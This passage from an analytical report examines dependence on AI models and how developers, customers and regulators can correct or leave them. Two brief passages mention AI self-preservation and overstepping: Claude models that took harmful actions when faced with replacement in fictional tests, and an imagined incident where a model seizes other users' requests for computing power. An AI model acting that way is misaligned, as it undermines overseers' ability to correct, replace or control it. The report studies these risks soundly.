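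This argument is about reliance on AI labour in general. A country could replace all its AI models every year and still be unable to manage without AI, so the argument does not imply that any particular model, dataset or protocol will last.

### How a delay could become permanent

For a single artefact, the argument depends on three steps. First, reliance delays a correction. Second, new institutions, such as training courses, approval procedures and laws, form around the uncorrected artefact during the delay. Third, these institutions make the correction harder, which delays it further and gives more institutions time to form.

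The last step matters most for how long the dependence lasts. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that somebody corrects the artefact. If that chance stays the same, the artefact will almost certainly not survive for twenty years. It may well survive if the chance halves every year because more institutions are resisting:

| Chance of correction | Chance that the artefact is still uncorrected after 20 years |
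|---|---|
| 30% every year | 0.08% |
| 10% every year | 12% |
| 30% in the first year, then half as much each year | 51% |
| 30% and 15% in alternate years | 0.6% |

In the third row, an artefact that survives the first three years has a 93% chance of surviving all twenty, so even a short early delay would have a lasting effect. The fourth row starts the same way, but every two years something, such as a new generation of models, makes everyone reconsider what they use. The chance of correction goes back up to 30% each time, and the dependence soon ends. These numbers are invented, but they show that a long delay so far is not enough to support a prediction of decades of dependence, because the chance of correction also has to keep falling.

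There is good evidence that reliance delays corrections. It kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Claude in use at the Pentagon for months, although both withdrawals still went ahead.

Institutions can also form around an artefact with a known or disputed fault, as they did with the stroke table and with the compute threshold that California and New York copied from a revoked federal order. But these examples only partly fit the chain, because reliance had not caused the delay in correction. For most of that time nobody seems to have tried to correct the stroke table, and both states were free to choose another number.

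The evidence that resistance to correction grows is the weakest. Some researchers defended the stroke table by citing its popularity, and some websites still recommend SWE-bench Verified. But New York rewrote part of its definition before the law took effect, and the maintainers of MCP removed the protocol's handshake although it was already in wide use. The stroke table comes closest to completing the chain, but nobody has measured whether it is becoming harder to correct.

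Older technologies have lasted for decades. The QWERTY keyboard has been in use since 1873, although Liebowitz and Margolis disputed that keeping it was a mistake.

### Why rapid replacement may prevent this

AI developers replace their leading models within months. The lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Even GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for less than fifteen months. An organisation that keeps its old model for ten years would fall further behind its competitors with each new release, so switching should eventually become worthwhile.

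Frequent replacement also changes how people build. If an insurer expects its model to disappear within two years, it has good reason to save its test letters and keep its prompts easy to adapt. Doing so makes the next switch easier than the last. In the chain above, by contrast, each year of use makes the artefact harder to replace.

AI can also reduce the cost of moving. *Porting* a large program, which means rewriting it for a different programming language or type of computer, can take a team years. Developers reportedly used AI to port Bun, a 535,496-line program for running JavaScript, in 11 days. If AI keeps improving, a migration that is too expensive in 2026 may be cheap in 2030, so dependents that seem locked in may be able to move if they wait.

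*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) reports that an index of software companies' shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, amid investors' fears that customers would use AI to build replacements for the software they rented.

AI may also make faults easier to find. OpenAI used AI agents to examine suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and similar agents could check the datasets and software that people rely on. Finding faults earlier would leave less time for institutions to form. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection also applies, since companies can profit from organising a switch when it is worthwhile.

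This is a strong case against decades of dependence on any one model. It is a weaker guide to migration in general, because ported software is unusually easy to check. The old program defines what the new one should do, so developers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. A hospital that switches models has no such test for whether its doctors will notice the new model's mistakes.

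A quick migration can also introduce new faults. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites a study of 304,362 changes that AI tools made to projects on GitHub. The study found 484,606 problems in them, most of them signs of poor design rather than outright errors. About a quarter of the problems it tracked were still there in the latest version it examined.

Klotz adds that, by a common rule of thumb, 60–80% of a program's total cost goes on running, maintaining, improving and finally retiring it. If that still holds, making the programming free would reduce the total by at most 40%. He concludes that predictions of the end of rented software are overstated for most kinds of business software. He expects in-house replacements to make most sense for simple tools and for software that sets a company apart from its competitors, and he expects companies to mostly keep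 buying regulated and critical systems. He reasons from economic theory and earlier research and does not measure how much AI has reduced the cost of any particular switch.

### What can outlast the model

Customers who replace their models every year may still keep the protocol that connects those models to other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) works with models from competing companies, so an organisation can change its model without rebuilding those connections. This makes models easier to replace, but it also gives organisations a reason to keep the protocol. The maintainers can still change MCP, as they did in the July 2026 revision, but they have to do so separately, because replacing a model leaves the protocol unchanged.

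Evaluation methods can also outlast models, and replacing models may strengthen the influence of a test's faults. If 50 of the insurer's 1,000 test letters have the wrong answers and it chooses the highest-scoring model every year, it will tend to favour models that repeat those errors. Developers released many new models in the eighteen months before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, but those releases did not fix the test.

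*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined hospital that replaces the wrong part of a system. One model turns doctors' speech into text for patients' records, and another reads those records to estimate which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An update makes the speech model worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents use them. The resulting errors in the records make the sepsis model's estimates worse. The hospital sees that the sepsis model is failing and buys a different one, but the new model's estimates may be wrong too if it relies on text from the same speech model.

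How easily the hospital can correct the fault depends on whether one company supplies all the parts. If each part comes from a different company, the hospital can replace any one of them, but it may not know which is at fault, and the suppliers may not know of each other. If one company supplies the whole system, that company can find the fault more easily by testing the parts together. But the hospital may be unable to reject one part and keep the rest, and leaving the company would mean replacing everything. Measures that make models easier to swap therefore need to include records of which models feed into which.

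Hopkins and colleagues also describe *reduced optionality*, a gradual loss of choice as customers adapt their software, workflows and staff training to a few large suppliers. They drew on published research and information about real companies and products, but did no interviews, surveys or fieldwork. The hospital example illustrates how a fault could survive a replacement but provides no evidence of how often this happens.

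### Dependence on the tools that make software

A company that could easily rebuild any one of its programs might still depend on the AI that does the rebuilding. Schieferdecker, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin, calls this *software production lock-in*. She distinguishes it from dependence on a platform for running software or on a provider of computing infrastructure.

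Suppose a retailer uses one supplier's AI agent to write and maintain all its programs. Over five years, its staff write instructions that suit the agent, store the company's technical knowledge in a form the agent can use, and design tests around the agent's usual mistakes. With the agent, the retailer can replace its stock-control program in a week, but to replace the agent it would have to rework the instructions, stored knowledge and tests behind every program it owns.

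Klotz reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He argues that a company that builds software with AI owns the code but still depends on somebody else's AI infrastructure. Some suppliers of rented software are also using AI to tailor their products more closely to each customer's work, which makes those products harder to replace.

This kind of dependence can begin quickly. Klotz cites an analysis of more than 129,000 public GitHub projects, which found that 16–23% had adopted AI coding agents within months of the agents becoming generally available. But projects that adopt an agent may still be able to leave it, and many may use several. Schieferdecker's chapter is a conceptual analysis and does not measure the effort or expense of switching agents. An AI agent might also help translate the retailer's instructions and tests for its own replacement, so software production lock-in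 might last no longer than the other kinds.

People may also lose the skills they would need to work without AI or to judge its work. Schieferdecker compares programmers with typesetters, whose craft largely disappeared in the 1980s when desktop publishing let authors and designers lay out pages themselves. She cites a study of professional developers in which 82% said they were spending less time writing code. This change in how they work does not establish that they have become worse at programming. Many were spending more time checking code, a skill people would need to make corrections.

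If people did lose such skills, the loss could outlast every model they had used, since an organisation cannot replace experienced programmers as quickly as it can download a model. Retraining might take years and would require someone who still had the skills to teach them. This seems the most plausible way for reliance to have effects over decades, but the evidence for it is thin. Hopkins and colleagues left the loss of competence out of their analysis because it can happen with simple AI systems as well as with long supply chains.

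### How long ties between companies have lasted

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on suppliers. The researchers used software to search Google, one month at a time, for public documents about 36 large model developers. They then used a language model to read each document and record which organisations supplied, financed or worked with each other. From more than 13,000 documents dated November 2022 to October 2026, they built a network of 4,520 organisations, leaving out those that appeared in fewer than three records.

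Documents linked Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months, and Anthropic and Google in 44 of them. OpenAI replaced its leading model several times over that period, so a relationship between companies can outlast the models it involves.

But these figures measure how often documents mention a tie, not how hard it would be to end. The data show Microsoft investing in OpenAI in all 48 months, presumably because a few large deals were covered repeatedly. In April 2026, one article described the partnership as no longer exclusive and another as fraying. Two companies can also stay together for years because the arrangement suits both.

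The network is heavily concentrated. Among companies, the most connected tenth account for about 80% of the ties. Some of this concentration comes from the method, because a search that starts from 36 model developers will find many ties to them. Cen and colleagues also report that concentration is rising. Two of their measures support this, but a third suggests it is falling. The third estimates how many equally connected companies would produce the same concentration, and that number has broadly risen.

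They checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the rest, one had an error and four had sources that could no longer be checked. The individual records therefore seem fairly reliable, but private deals and many sources in other languages are missing. Measuring lock-in would also require data on what customers paid when they changed supplier, how long it took and how many gave up.

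A long relationship with a supplier also does not prevent corrections, since a hospital could stay with one company for thirty years and receive a repaired model whenever somebody found a fault. The danger is that the supplier has less incentive to make repairs, an effect Burnat and Davidson modelled.

### When new models learn from people who used the old ones

Replacing a model might even help to preserve an error. Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and earlier models may have influenced those people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this feedback loop could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change. The paper studies beliefs rather than reliance on an artefact, but its hypothesis challenges the argument from rapid turnover, because each new model can continue the loop.

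In their mathematical model, one AI system and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements with random errors. In every round, the AI combines everybody's estimates, and each person combines the AI's answer with their own measurements. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told it, so they count the same evidence again. The AI also recounts evidence when people report their new estimates.

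Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0.1 means counting the other's evidence at a tenth of its claimed strength. On each trip from the people to the AI and back, the weight of old evidence is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and weights of 0.1, this product is exactly 1. If both weights are 0.11, it is 1.21, and after 20 round trips the old evidence counts about 45 times as much as it should. New measurements add only a steady amount, so they can't outweigh it, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if and only if the product is 1 or less.

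We don't know whether real users are above that threshold. Even a large group could be below it, because people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows. People also check facts elsewhere, which would weaken the loop. Developers can weaken it too, by improving models with evidence other than human opinions, such as whether a program runs.

Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. Each held an opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same model summarising everybody's opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and given them no new evidence, so real people might behave quite differently.

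The researchers looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the overall trend gives the hypothesis only mixed support.

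Qiu and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. In a separate analysis, they followed the most active 1% of users and took account of differences between them. Variety declined on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure. They say they aren't certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

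Even a confirmed drop in the range of ideas people write about would not establish lock-in, because those people may not believe anything false, and a year of messages cannot show whether they would resist correction. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to give the agents new evidence as well as the authority's opinion, which would test whether a mistaken group can still change its mind.

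## What developers can do before and at release

An artefact is easiest to correct before anyone depends on it, so developers can take some of the easiest precautions before release. Some precautions slow the growth of reliance, and others make it easier for dependents to move once a fault appears.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives an artefact to a small group before releasing it more widely, so that faults may be found while few dependents would have to switch to a corrected version.

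OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that writes text, in stages in 2019. In February it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI could not take back any version it had published, since anyone could download the weights, but at each stage it could still decide whether to release the next, larger one.

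OpenAI had not published a result that would stop it from releasing the next version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' text was. The May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In its November announcement, OpenAI cited the small difference between the August version and the full model as a reason to release the full model. If it had set a limit of 6.5 in advance, it would not have released the August version. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

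A release stage therefore preserves the ability to turn back only if somebody has said in advance what would stop the next stage. Suppose 1,000 people try a model and three report serious errors. A developer that had promised to stop after two such reports would have to stop. Without that promise, someone can argue for going ahead because 997 people had no trouble, and by then customers are waiting for the wider release.

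The rule also has to set how many people must try the model, because a small group will probably miss rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 5,000, the chance that at least one person encounters it is 2% with 100 users, 18% with 1,000 and 86% with 10,000.

In 2026 developers limited who could use some models and what those models would do. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The general version refuses advanced requests about hacking. A separate programme, Daybreak, gives approved security staff more access, in two tiers that OpenAI's *Changelog* describes.

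Restricting one ability keeps reliance on it small even if millions of people use the rest of the model. A few days between release stages are enough to catch a crash but not a harm that builds up over weeks. Reliance can also spread quickly to sensitive work. On 24 November, less than twelve weeks after the first release, OpenAI began offering a version of Astra set up for clinical questions.

Restricting access to a model means that fewer people can look for faults such as GPT-4o's flattery, and that the developer chooses who they are. It also concentrates the benefits, since a company with early access to a model that finds security flaws can repair its own software while others wait. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) suggests that a developer could give outside auditors more freedom than ordinary customers, including the ability to fine-tune the model. This would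 improve scrutiny, though the developer would still choose the auditors.

A developer that withholds its own model also can't stop others from releasing a similar one. Two graduate students at Brown University released a replication of the full-size GPT-2 in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

### Planned endings

A supplier can tell customers at launch how long a hosted model will last. Three large suppliers do this to different degrees:

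| Supplier | End date given at launch | Minimum notice before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Fixed, 18 months after launch | 60 days, as a reminder |
| Anthropic | Earliest possible date, usually a year after launch | 60 days |
| OpenAI | None | Six months for most models |

The Microsoft row shows the standard rule, as of May 2026, for models sold through Microsoft's cloud, including OpenAI's. Microsoft does not grant extensions, but reserves the right to retire a model sooner over a security or compliance problem. A year earlier, it gave only the earliest possible retirement date, typically a year after launch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still gives earliest possible dates.

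A fixed retirement date gives customers a reason to keep their software easy to move, and they gain nothing by delaying in the hope of an extension. Microsoft also closes a model to new customers after twelve months. If 100 customers join each month, 1,200 have to move at the end instead of 1,800. Existing customers can still build more on the model in its last six months, so total reliance on it may keep growing.

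With eighteen months' warning, the insurer that has tuned its prompt to one model would know the end date from the start but have only three or four months to test the official replacement. Microsoft chooses that replacement 90 to 120 days before the old model's end date, because a model it named earlier might no longer be the best one available. An organisation that needs a year for approvals would have to choose its own replacement instead of waiting for Microsoft's.

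Microsoft can also make the change automatically for some customers. On 31 March 2026 it moved customers on its standard plan from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Customers can instead choose never to upgrade, but then their software stops working on the end date. With an automatic upgrade, work on the insurer's letters continues, but the new model may make mistakes that nobody has tested for. If the software stops instead, the work is disrupted, but someone will notice the problem.

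Retiring models on a planned date also forces people to leave sound models. If no fault ever appears in a model, its users gain only practice from the work of switching. No supplier seems to have published figures on whether switching takes less work for customers who know the date in advance.

An end date applies only to the host that sets it. In June 2026, Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. For customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Microsoft's date was 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's. If OpenAI found a serious fault in GPT-4o, it would have to make sure Microsoft acted too. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner that holds a model's weights to act in such cases.

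Even one supplier's model names can confuse people. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version behind it was retired. OpenAI's list gives the same end date for both. OpenAI also publishes end dates in a format that programs can read, so a customer's software can check them daily and warn its owner.

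### Trial outages

An announcement that a service is ending reaches only people who read it. A supplier can also run a *trial outage*, switching the service off briefly before the real end, so that people who depend on it without knowing find out while it can still be restored. GitHub did this in 2020 before it stopped accepting passwords from programs that used its API.

Google has used outages to prevent excessive reliance on a service it meant to keep. Its book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Chubby, an internal system that many other Google programs used. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers built services that could not work without it. Google therefore began taking it down deliberately in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. Engineers who had added an unsafe dependency found out soon afterwards, while it was still easy to remove.

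For a hosted model, a trial outage would be most useful for finding indirect dependents. The supplier already knows which accounts send it requests, but it may not know that one of them belongs to a company whose product summarises notes for forty hospitals. The hospitals may not know which model the product uses, and losing the summaries for an hour would give them a reason to ask.

If a program runs once a month, a one-day outage on a random date has about a 1 in 30 chance of affecting it. An outage on the last working day of the month is more likely to affect it, since many monthly tasks run then. Some software retries automatically or switches to another model, so its owners may not notice the outage.

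Trial outages can also hurt people. A supplier could exempt hospitals, but that would leave backup procedures untested where a failure would do the most damage. It might be better to agree a time with hospitals when extra staff are on hand. The published retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not provide for trial outages. Chubby is only partial evidence that trial outages would work for AI models, because Google could order its own engineers to remove a dependency.

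### Keeping a protocol able to change

Protocols usually contain *extension points*, places where a later version can add something new. These can stop working if nobody uses them, as happened in TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. A browser opens a connection by sending lists of the options it supports, such as encryption methods. The server picks options it knows and must ignore the rest, so that browsers can offer new ones without breaking old servers.

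Suppose a programmer writes server software that rejects the whole connection when it receives an unknown option. The software works as long as browsers offer only familiar options, so nobody notices the mistake, and other people install it. Years later, a browser offers a new encryption method and can no longer connect to any of these servers. If they run 2% of websites, users will blame the browser, and its maker will probably withdraw the new method.

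*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (RFC 8701; Benjamin, 2020) compares this to a joint that has rusted shut. It reserves sets of meaningless values, including 16 for encryption methods, and browsers can add one to the options they offer. A correct server ignores it, while a faulty server fails at once, probably while its programmer is still testing it. The values are scattered and chosen at random to discourage programmers from writing a special rule for them.

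GREASE thus keeps the number of faulty servers from growing unnoticed, but only if the failures are visible. A browser that automatically retried without the meaningless value would hide them, so Benjamin advises against such retries.

In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), Thomson and Pauly (2021) collect cases from across the internet and conclude that extension points rarely stay usable unless people actively use them. Email software constantly receives new header fields (the labelled lines at the top of a message), so it has to be able to ignore unfamiliar ones. TLS had a sound method for agreeing on a version, but so many servers and network devices mishandled new version numbers that the designers of TLS 1.3 had to invent a new one.

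An extension point can be repaired, but not easily. Some servers for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could not handle an extension called EDNS. Other software worked around this by retrying without EDNS, so the faulty servers stayed in use. The makers and operators of DNS software eventually agreed to remove the workaround together on 1 February 2019. Thomson and Pauly write that this took "an enormous coordination effort" and cut most users off from a small number of servers.

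GREASE tests only whether a program ignores what it does not recognise, which is a small part of supporting a real change. It did not fit the old TLS method for agreeing on a version. Thomson and Pauly say that it has revealed problems in some cases with TLS but remains unproven more generally. It also depends on enough people accepting occasional failures for the sake of future changes. Regular use is also not always necessary to keep change possible. SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required programs to discard messages in a version they did not recognise, and later versions spread without much trouble.

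MCP's six-monthly releases should give its extension points regular use, and its maintainers could also reserve meaningless values. A model supplier can make change routine in a similar way. OpenAI regularly points the model name chat-latest to a newer model, so developers who use that name have to cope with each change soon after it happens. But OpenAI recommends other models for finished products, whose owners usually want the behaviour they tested. The insurer could use chat-latest for its tests and a dated version for real letters, and so discover early which of its instructions the next model will not follow as intended.

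### Knowing who the dependents are

A developer that finds a fault needs to know whom to warn. It is far easier to find out for a hosted model than for an open-weight one:

| Method | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Register of dependents | Customers can register when they sign up, but their own customers stay hidden | A download form misses everyone who gets a copy elsewhere |
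| Usage records | The supplier sees which account uses which model | The developer sees downloads, not use |
| Notices | Email to active accounts | A public announcement that holders may not see |
| Licence terms | The supplier can cut off those who break them | The developer has to find the holder and may have to sue |

Usage records also help customers. Anthropic lets them export a file that breaks down their use by model and by *API key*, the password a program uses to reach the model. A company that gives each program its own key can see which programs still use a model that Anthropic is about to retire. If several programs share a key, the company can't tell them apart in the file.

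Anthropic emails customers who actively use a retiring model through its own API. It tells customers who use Claude through a cloud company to check the retirement dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and one Google service set their own retirement schedules.

Indirect dependents are harder to reach. O'Brien and colleagues say that a supplier would need identity checks and data-sharing agreements to know who uses its customers' products. These would cost money and reduce privacy somewhat, and many companies would resist revealing their best customers to a supplier. A supplier could instead require each customer to pass on safety notices, without learning who receives them.

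Most methods fail for open-weight models because copies spread without the original page or its terms, which is also why MS-Celeb-1M was so persistent. As a partial remedy, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computers could ask customers to register models they run on a large scale, but expect this to be hard to verify and enforce. Registration also wouldn't cover small models run on personal computers.

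### Keeping a way back

People who rely on a faulty model can leave it quickly if they have an earlier version to return to. OpenAI was able to reverse the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it still had the previous version. But an older version is a useful fallback only if it still runs, works with the customer's current prompts, and does not share the fault. A customer can check that it runs and works with their prompts by sending it some test requests every month. Shared faults are harder to check for in advance, because successive models are often built with similar data and methods.

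On 4 November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public and every model it used heavily inside the company from then on. It promised to do so for at least as long as the company exists. In the blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised the promise for going beyond anything they had seen from other AI laboratories, but said that Anthropic still had to find practical ways to preserve some access to old models.

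Preserving a model is much cheaper than keeping it available to users. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive, whereas the processors needed to run the model cost $200,000 or more. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves. It calls preservation a small first step that means it could make old models available again.

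The commitment could help researchers who later want to study an old model, and Anthropic if a new model has a fault that an older one lacked. It offers no immediate help to a customer whose software stopped working when Anthropic retired a model, because Anthropic has not promised to restore any particular model by any date.

The one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and to developers who ask for it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic chose this model partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and that the company is not committing to do the same for every model. A developer who receives access can keep old software working, but access by request is a weak basis for a new product.

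Anthropic also had safety and model-welfare reasons for the commitment. In tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when faced with replacement and given no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that preserving the weights will make such behaviour less likely. It also thinks that models might have interests that matter morally, though it calls this its most speculative reason.

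Preservation can conflict with correction in extreme cases. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying a model as a possible response to a catastrophic fault, because nobody can steal or misuse weights that no longer exist. Anthropic's preservation commitment includes no exception for a model that proves too dangerous to keep.

### A plan for correcting models after release

*Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, brings many of these precautions together. They took much of their approach from how companies handle computer break-ins. They argue that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others will appear later, when people find new ways to use a model. Their plan covers only models that the developer can still control. They say the restrictions are largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

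A developer with only an off switch may hesitate to use it, so the plan includes milder responses:

| Response | Example | Likely effect on dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block suspected misusers, or serve only approved customers | Most are unaffected, or only approved customers keep access |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Work slows down |
| Limit abilities | Filter dangerous answers, or shorten the text the model can take in | Some tasks fail, such as those with long prompts |
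| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using other software | Some products have to close or change |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model or, at the extreme, destroy it | Everyone needs a substitute |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic messages, and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Few people or products depended on either by then. The researchers worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that are built into many products.

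Most of the work comes before anything goes wrong. The developer identifies the dangers it should watch for and sets a trigger for each. It writes a plan that specifies who may restrict the model, and trains staff to follow that plan. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whose work affects safety. A fallback can be an older model, ordinary software or a person.

One of their imagined incidents begins at one in the morning, when about 15% of a model's answers suddenly have nothing to do with the questions. This exceeds the developer's 3% limit for unsatisfactory answers, so the system automatically cuts off everyone except a list of essential customers. The security team then finds signs of a hack, and its leader shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep, as the plan allows. The model itself turns out to be the cause. It has been taking over other users' requests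 to gain computing power. Before bringing back an older model, the developer checks whether that model could do the same.

Without a trigger and someone with authority to act, the company would have spent those hours deciding what counted as an emergency. But if a trigger is set too low, the developer will cut off customers over false alarms, and staff might stop taking the alarms seriously.

O'Brien and colleagues cover dependents' losses less fully. They recommend warning customers in safety-critical work first and considering refunds or credits. They also want contracts to exempt emergency corrections from promises about service availability, which would remove a financial incentive to rush repairs. Without an exemption, a developer that owed its customers 1 million for each day a model was unavailable could save 9 million by restoring it after one day with a hasty repair instead of taking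 ten days to repair it properly.

But the exemption leaves customers with the loss, which may give them more reason to move to a copy that no developer can switch off. O'Brien and colleagues briefly mention another option, in which developers pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, with rules to stop members from relying on the others to pay. If the pool also compensated customers, both sides would have less reason to resist a correction. O'Brien and colleagues say the best way to compensate downstream products and their users is unclear. They also warn that a contract can require customers to have a fallback without ensuring that it works, and that in some fields it may be safer to limit the use of AI.

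### What developers have adopted since 2023

Developers now use several of the plan's responses. OpenAI has restored an earlier version of a model, switched sensitive conversations to a different model, and given approved security staff more access than other users. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the government's order. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model early for safety or security reasons, much as O'Brien and colleagues recommended.

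These examples do not show that the plan influenced anyone. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that companies already had some of the tools. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute, repeats the main recommendations in its passage on deployment corrections but does not report there that any developer had adopted them.

There is less evidence of the parts that would protect dependents. The retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft advise customers to test a replacement, but they do not require safety-critical customers to maintain a fallback, and they offer no compensation for the work of moving. Private contracts with large customers may include both. Customers on restricted releases may have even less protection. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice only for publicly released models. In early December 2026, almost six months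 after it deprecated Claude Mythos Preview, it had not announced when it would retire the model.

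## What customers and public authorities can do once reliance has begun

Most of the preparation for losing a model falls to its customers. Public authorities can require some of this preparation by law, and can order a correction that a supplier would not make voluntarily.

### Planning an exit before it is needed

A customer first has to know what it uses. TechTarget's *7 best practices to avoid AI vendor lock-in* recommends regular audits of every part of a system that depends on an outside provider. For the insurer that sorts letters with a hosted model, a useful audit entry would name the model's exact version, the programs and staff that use it, its end date and anything the insurer could not take to another supplier. It would also include an estimate of how long leaving would take and the date someone last tested this. Indirect uses will be harder to list, because software the insurer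 rents may contain a model it never chose. The insurer can ask each software supplier which models its products run on.

The insurer also needs a way to tell whether a different model can do the work. It can keep its test letters and their correct answers in ordinary files on its own computers, so that it still has them if a supplier closes its testing service. The tests should check the result, such as whether a complaint reached the right department. If they compare a new model's wording with the old model's, a better model will score lower because its wording is different.

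A service's price is a poor guide to what leaving it would cost. An engineer who writes the blog Tech Trenches ran search systems for dozens of clients on text-embedding-3-small, the model that OpenAI mistakenly told customers it was shutting down. The engineer estimated that moving all the systems to another model would take weeks and tens of thousands of dollars, although OpenAI charged two cents per million tokens for text-embedding-3-small. The engineer could accept this because they had kept the original documents and a program to recompute the embeddings. This is one person's estimate of a move that never took place, but anyone with a large stored collection would face the same kind of work.

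An *abstraction layer* can make the technical part of a switch easy. The insurer's programs send all requests in one format, and a separate program translates them for whichever supplier is in use. Switching supplier may then mean changing only one line of settings. But Tech Trenches warns that a new model behind the same interface still behaves differently, so the insurer has to run all its tests again.

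Sending some real work to a second supplier reveals problems that tests miss. If the insurer receives 2,000 letters a day and sends 100 of them to another company's model, its staff learn that model's mistakes, and its prompt, contract and security approval for that model stay up to date. The approval may matter most, since the Pentagon's replacement models had to pass security reviews before anyone could use them on classified networks. However, the insurer has to maintain a second prompt and may get worse results on those 100 letters.

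The customer can also rehearse leaving. Tech Trenches suggests describing a replacement system in code, leaving it switched off, and starting it once a quarter. The drill is a useful test only if staff restore realistic data and the system passes the usual tests. Suppose each quarterly drill takes two days of work, for a total of eight days a year, and the drills reduce the work of a sudden exit from 60 days to 10. They then save more work than they take, on average, if the chance of a sudden exit is above 16% a year. If one drill a year worked as well, that threshold would fall to 4%.

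### When both suppliers fail together

A second supplier helps only if it is likely to keep working when the first one fails. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if that 5% includes a 4% chance of an event that stops both, such as a failure at a cloud company that hosts them, the chance of losing both is about 4%, only a fifth lower than the risk with one supplier.

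Suppliers can share things that their brochures don't show. Their products may run on the same underlying model, or on different models in the same data centre. As Tech Trenches points out, two American suppliers also answer to the same Commerce Department, which mattered in June 2026 when the government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models.

Models can also share faults, because developers train them on similar data, and the insurer can measure the overlap with its own tests. If one model gets 100 of the 1,000 letters wrong and the other gets 70 wrong, both would fail on about seven of the same letters if their mistakes were unrelated. If both fail on 50, most of the second model's mistakes are on letters the first also got wrong. The second model could still take over if the first supplier disappeared, but it would be a poor replacement if the insurer was leaving because of those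 shared mistakes.

### The NHS and Palantir's data platform

A contract can give a customer the right to leave on a date that is too early for it to leave in practice. England's National Health Service (NHS) faced this problem in 2026 with its Federated Data Platform, which connects information from separate hospital systems so that staff can, for example, see free beds and operating theatres in one place. The platform is not an AI model, but a model built into as many hospitals would be subject to the same procurement timetable.

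In November 2023, a group of companies led by the American software firm Palantir won the contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes its commitment to the supplier as incremental. The first term began in March 2024 and lasts three years, after which the government can extend the contract by two years, then one, then one more. Powell (2026) notes in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for members of parliament (MPs), that people often call the option of stopping in March 2027 "the break clause". However, the contract would end then unless the government extended it, so stopping would not require a break clause.

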